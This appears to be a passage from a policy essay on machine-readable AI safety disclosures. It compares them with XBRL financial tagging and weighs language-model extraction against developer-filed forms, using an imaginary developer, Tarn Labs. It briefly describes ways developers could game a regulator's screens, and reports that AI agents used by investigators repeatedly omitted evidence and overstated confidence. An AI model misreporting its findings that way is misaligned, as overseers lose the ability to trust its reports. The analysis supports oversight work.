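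Companies can also switch to a kind of manipulation that a screen does not measure. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that companies manipulated accruals less after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on financial reporting. But they relied more on real changes to the business, such as cutting spending to raise the year's profit. An accruals model would have shown an improvement. The study concerns a change in the law, but a screen that companies know about could have the same effect.

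AI developers could adapt in similar ways without making a false statement. If a regulator flagged every model that refused fewer than 90 per cent of the requests in a known test, a developer could train its model on requests like those and neglect others. It could also replace a test that its model failed with a respectable one that the model passed. If software searched reports for phrases such as "exceeded the threshold", the developer could write instead that a result "warranted further study". A regulator could reduce the problem by keeping some test questions secret and changing them often, but it could then give developers less help in preparing for its checks.

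Officials may also start to treat a complete form as a sign of a safe model. Evaluation Cards gives each test a completeness score based on 28 fields, and Reuel and colleagues describe the score's main limitation as "adequacy not rigor". The score measures whether the test is documented, not whether it is good. If Tarn filled in all 28 fields for an easy hacking test and a competitor filled in 20 for a difficult one, a ranking by completeness would put Tarn first. Evaluation Cards avoids this by assigning no grades, pass marks or completeness rankings, but an official or journalist could easily make a ranking from the scores.

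### How much harder is a false story to maintain?

Structured fields still make lying riskier. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. An official can check specific figures against the developer's records, which makes a ban on false statements much easier to enforce.

Specific questions can help even when nobody checks every answer, because an employee who would approve a vague paragraph may refuse to sign a specific statement she knows is false. In 2025, METR gave OpenAI a checklist of assurances about its evaluation of GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers increased its confidence that the results were not misleading.

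Each person who knows the truth adds to the risk. Suppose six Tarn employees know the real LabFix score, and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the lie in any year. The chance that at least one does so is 26 per cent in the first year and 60 per cent within three. (In practice their decisions would affect each other, and a company that frightened one of them might silence all six.)

Filing more documents does not increase the risk of detection in the same way. If Tarn fills in its California report, its EU report and its system card from one database, changing the score there changes it in all three. Structured filing may make a consistent lie easier, because nobody has to rewrite the prose. The lie is harder to maintain when it has to match records that Tarn doesn't control, such as an outside laboratory's results, a cloud company's bills or a victim's account of an incident.

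For many important questions about AI safety, there are few outside records, because the logs, the unreleased models and the staff who understand them are all inside one company. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident reviewed about 1,300 very long transcripts, yet MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. The investigators also used agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with the analysis, but these repeatedly omitted evidence and expressed too much confidence. Without OpenAI's cooperation, the investigators could have published a careful report that missed much of what happened.

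In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke METR's access, and METR has social ties to AI companies that would disqualify an accountant from auditing them. METR discloses that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a research center with employees of AI companies.

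METR's willingness to publish criticism is evidence that it doesn't merely endorse what Anthropic tells it. But its reviews cannot show what it would find if Anthropic withheld something important. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it too. Anthropic's redactions in November show how much publishing that evidence depends on the company.

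A regulator could avoid some of this dependence if the law let it demand logs, interview staff without their managers present, keep its own copies and watch tests being run on the developer's computers. It would also have to use those powers, which NHTSA did not do with car makers' early-warning reports.

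## Do language models make tagging unnecessary?

When the SEC adopted XBRL in 2009, software needed labels to find a figure reliably. A language model can now read a long system card in minutes, find the test scores and put each one in a database next to the sentence it came from. A regulator could write 40 questions and use its own model to answer them for every report that a dozen developers publish, without requiring anything more from the developers. It could also apply the questions to past reports, and add a new one in an afternoon without proposing a rule and waiting for comments.

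Extraction would avoid some weaknesses of forms, too. Reuel and colleagues note that people have mostly not adopted documentation they must fill in by hand. Tags also cover only what someone defined in advance. *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures* (2026) describes software that uses narrative passages from annual reports that the tagged data omit, and notes that custom tags can make the tagged data differ from the report.

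Recent accuracy figures support the objection. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of research on routing work among AI models, used frontier models to extract standard fields from the papers. It checked 150 papers by hand and found that 96.8 per cent of the fields were correct, or about one error in every 31 fields.

Other results look worse, partly because the researchers counted differently. In *DarkMatterFM-Registry* (2026), GPT-5.5 turned physics papers into structured cards, and a Claude model that graded 75 of the cards found 81 to 84 per cent of the sections entirely correct and none invented. But a section can contain several facts, and if each of five facts has a 96.8 per cent chance of being right, all five will be right only about 85 per cent of the time. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction* (2026) reports a best score of 84 per cent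 on ten chemical safety data sheets, below the 90 per cent threshold it set for use without human supervision.

### Company filings with and without tags

In the best-known test of whether tags help a language model, Marcelo Farr and three other academics asked a general-purpose model to find 26 kinds of accounting figure in 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023. They gave it the data as plain text, HTML (the format of web pages) or XBRL. The table combines results from Lugo (2026), *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*, and a summary by one of the academics, Markelevich (2025). The last row is calculated by subtraction.

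| Share of answers that were wrong | Plain text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All figures | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |
| Figures from the main statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Figures from the notes | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |
| Scale errors, such as thousands for millions | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |
| All other errors | 10.08% | 9.94% | 9.08% |

Nearly all of XBRL's overall advantage came from eliminating scale errors. Eliminating them would help an AI regulator less, because most safety results are percentages. In the notes to financial statements, XBRL reduced errors by about three-quarters. The notes are a closer parallel to system cards, which also scatter important details through long documents.

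The team later repeated the analysis with a newer version of Google's Gemini, which made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML. A regulator would therefore have to retest its system whenever it changed the language model it used. Otherwise, a developer's results might seem to change only because the regulator had switched models.

A smaller pilot in July 2026 found less difference between formats. *Does structured data actually help AI read company accounts?* (2026), by the consultancy Tesseract, tested one open model with 30 billion parameters on the accounts of three British companies. Out of 45 attempts to extract a figure, the model got 40 right from XBRL, 39 from PDF text and 36 from HTML. The XBRL version used 2.9 times as many tokens, which makes it more expensive to process. XBRL International warns that a model may read the same untagged report differently if the prompt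 changes slightly. In the pilot, answers varied even when the prompt stayed the same, and tagging did not prevent this. Repeated runs matched exactly only 28 to 67 per cent of the time.

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten small open models on 90 recent filings. A regulator can run such models on its own computers instead of sending confidential reports to an AI company. Each answer had to include a page number and an exact quotation containing the figure, which software then checked. The best model answered 84.5 per cent of the answerable questions correctly after a second try at answers that failed the check. Across all ten models, first-try accuracy was 79 per cent for current figures in the main statements and 41 per cent for numbers in prose.

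In that first round, 944 wrong answers passed every check. In 57 per cent of them the model gave the right digits at the wrong scale, and in another 30 per cent it took a figure from the wrong column of the right line. One model gave a Bank of America figure as −2,874 when the correct one, 3,145, was next to it. If a system card had columns for results with and without safeguards, a model could likewise take a figure from the wrong column, and its quotation would still be genuine.

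None of these tests of company filings used the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably make fewer errors. Nandula could measure the errors only because the companies' own XBRL tags provided an answer key. A regulator that relied only on extraction would have to pay people to create one.

Much of the publicity for these findings comes from organizations that exist to promote XBRL. Markelevich's summary appeared on the website of XBRL US. The SEC's June 2026 report to Congress cites the Farr study alongside a post by XBRL International, which then publicized the report in *The SEC tots up the value of tagged data* (2026). That article describes the gain as one over PDFs, although Farr and his co-authors tested plain text and HTML. In XBRL US's plan for another comparison, *XBRL MCP* (2026), the hypotheses all favor XBRL. XBRL International's *Beyond the hype* cites a benchmark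 on which the best models matched facts to the right entry in the full US taxonomy only 17 per cent of the time. Those models are now old, and choosing among thousands of accounting terms is much harder than filling in a safety form with 40 fields.

### How models read safety documents

In Zhu's study of safety frameworks, a Claude model coded all the commitments three separate times. The runs agreed more on whether a change was material than on the harder question of whether the developer had announced it fully, partly or not at all. Agreement was 0.92 to 0.94 on the first question and 0.76 to 0.80 on the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

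The runs also agreed with each other more than they agreed with Zhu. Over all the commitments, they scored 0.86 with each other on announcements but 0.69 to 0.71 against Zhu's codes at that stage, because they coded far more changes as partly announced. Zhu reread the disputed cases, had fresh copies of the model recode them, and settled the remaining disagreements. This review altered 125 codes for announcements, compared with 19 for whether a change was material. Zhu moved 84 of the 125 from "silent" to "partly announced", the code the models had used more often than Zhu. These revisions may have corrected Zhu's mistakes, or the models' output may have led Zhu to adopt a broader definition of "partly announced".

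Two other Claude models then coded a sample. On the three-way choice, their agreement with the final codes was 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that specialists require for even tentative conclusions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was also one of the developers whose frameworks the models read. This does not necessarily bias the results, but a regulator would be wise to compare models from several companies.

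Reuel and colleagues used a small Claude model to sort 635 AI tests into 18 subjects using only the tests' names. Human reviewers changed 17 of the results. The model had filed JudgeBench, which tests how well AI models grade answers, under law. More seriously for a regulator, it had left the safety label off four tests of hacking skill, so anyone searching for safety tests would have missed them.

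The same project's name-matching software is least reliable on test names. To file a score correctly, it must identify the model, the measure and the test. It would get all three right 66 per cent of the time, based on the accuracy the researchers measured for each and assuming the errors were independent. A language model might do better, but registration numbers for models and tests would make the guesswork unnecessary.

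### When several models agree

A regulator might have four models read each report and send a person only the answers on which they differ. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) tested this idea on 15,600 annual reports. Four models looked for numerical limits in companies' loan agreements, such as a cap on debt relative to earnings. About 5 per cent of the reports in which all four models found no limit did contain one. In an estimated one in eight of the reports that stated a limit, all four models missed it.

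Gun examined 16 of these misses and traced every one to something the models shared, such as the passages the software had selected for them or the kinds of clause the prompt requested. Better models would not help when the software had left out the relevant passage. A regulator would also need to check some of the unanimous answers against the full reports.

Definitions can matter even more than a model's reading skill. *From Prompt to Variable* (Gun, 2026) used four models to search annual reports for economic shocks that had affected the company. Gun then changed only which of the models' stored answers counted. One model's answers flagged 34 per cent of companies when only named events in the risk section counted, and 89 per cent when two more sections and a catch-all category were included. The companies flagged under the narrow definition seemed less likely than others to have trouble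 with their loans, while those flagged under the broad definition seemed more likely to.

An AI regulator would face the same problem if it asked its model to count "safety incidents" without defining them. Extraction can save developers from filling in a form, but someone still has to design the form and publish its definitions.

### What perfect reading would leave undone

If a regulator's language model never misread anything, it would save officials a great deal of time. They would not have to retype a figure or search a 200-page PDF for it, and software could draft a first comparison of all 12 developers.

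But the model cannot supply a fact that the report omits. If Tarn Labs, the imaginary developer, doesn't say whether Heron 3's safeguards were on during a test, the correct extraction is "not stated". A list of such gaps is useful if the model reliably marks them. Nandula tested ten models on 1,250 questions whose answers were not on the pages, and in 73 cases a model gave a made-up figure that passed every check. A required field prevents such gaps, because Tarn's filing would fail validation until Tarn filled in the field.

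The model also could not determine what an ambiguous sentence means. Suppose Tarn writes, "With up to ten attempts per question, Heron 3 scored 64 per cent." Heron may have solved 64 per cent of the questions at least once in ten tries, or averaged 64 per cent over all the tries. The second result would be much more impressive. Four models might all produce the first reading, but only Tarn knows which is right.

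The extracted value would also be the regulator's interpretation, not Tarn's statement. California's ban on false statements applies to what a developer says. If the regulator's database recorded one attempt per question and the true number was ten, Tarn could reply that it never gave the number as one. It would not have that defense if it had entered "1" in a clearly defined field.

### Who should fill in the fields?

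A regulator could have developers tag their own reports, extract the values itself with a language model, or extract them and ask the developers to confirm them. This comparison of the three options uses the earlier example of 12 developers with 40 fields each and a 2 per cent error rate. It assumes that the regulator's model gets 3.2 per cent of the values wrong, as in the review of AI research, that a person takes five minutes to check a value, and that developers who check the model's work catch nine errors in ten. All these rates except the 3.2 per cent are invented.

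| | Developers tag | Regulator extracts | Regulator extracts, developers confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' work | Fill in 40 fields each | None | About 3 hours of checking each |
| Regulator's work | Design the form and validate filings | Design the form, run the model and spend 40 hours on a full check | Design the form, run the model and process corrections |
| Wrong values | About 10 | About 15 before the check | 1 or 2 |
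| Who answers for a value | The developer | The regulator | The developer |

There are so few developers that even a full check would take one official only a week, so labor costs hardly favor extraction. Language models also make tagging cheaper. Tarn could have a model fill in the form from Tarn's test logs, which are a better source than the prose the regulator would have to use.

Confirmation looks the most accurate, but the estimate assumes that developers correct every kind of error equally well. A busy employee may approve 40 plausible values without checking them, and Tarn has little reason to correct a mistake that makes Heron 3 look safer. The regulator could leave a few randomly chosen fields blank for Tarn to fill in, then compare Tarn's entries with those from its own model. It could also treat a confirmed value as Tarn's own statement, so that knowingly confirming an error would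 have the same consequences as making a false statement.

Extraction alone is the obvious choice for old reports, and for a regulator that cannot require developers to fill in specific fields. For new reports, a regulator with that power could require developers to file the basic facts, such as model versions, test dates, settings and scores, and use its own language model to check them against the report. If Tarn's form recorded the safeguards as "off" while its system card described the model refusing questions in the same test, the regulator's model could flag both passages for an official.
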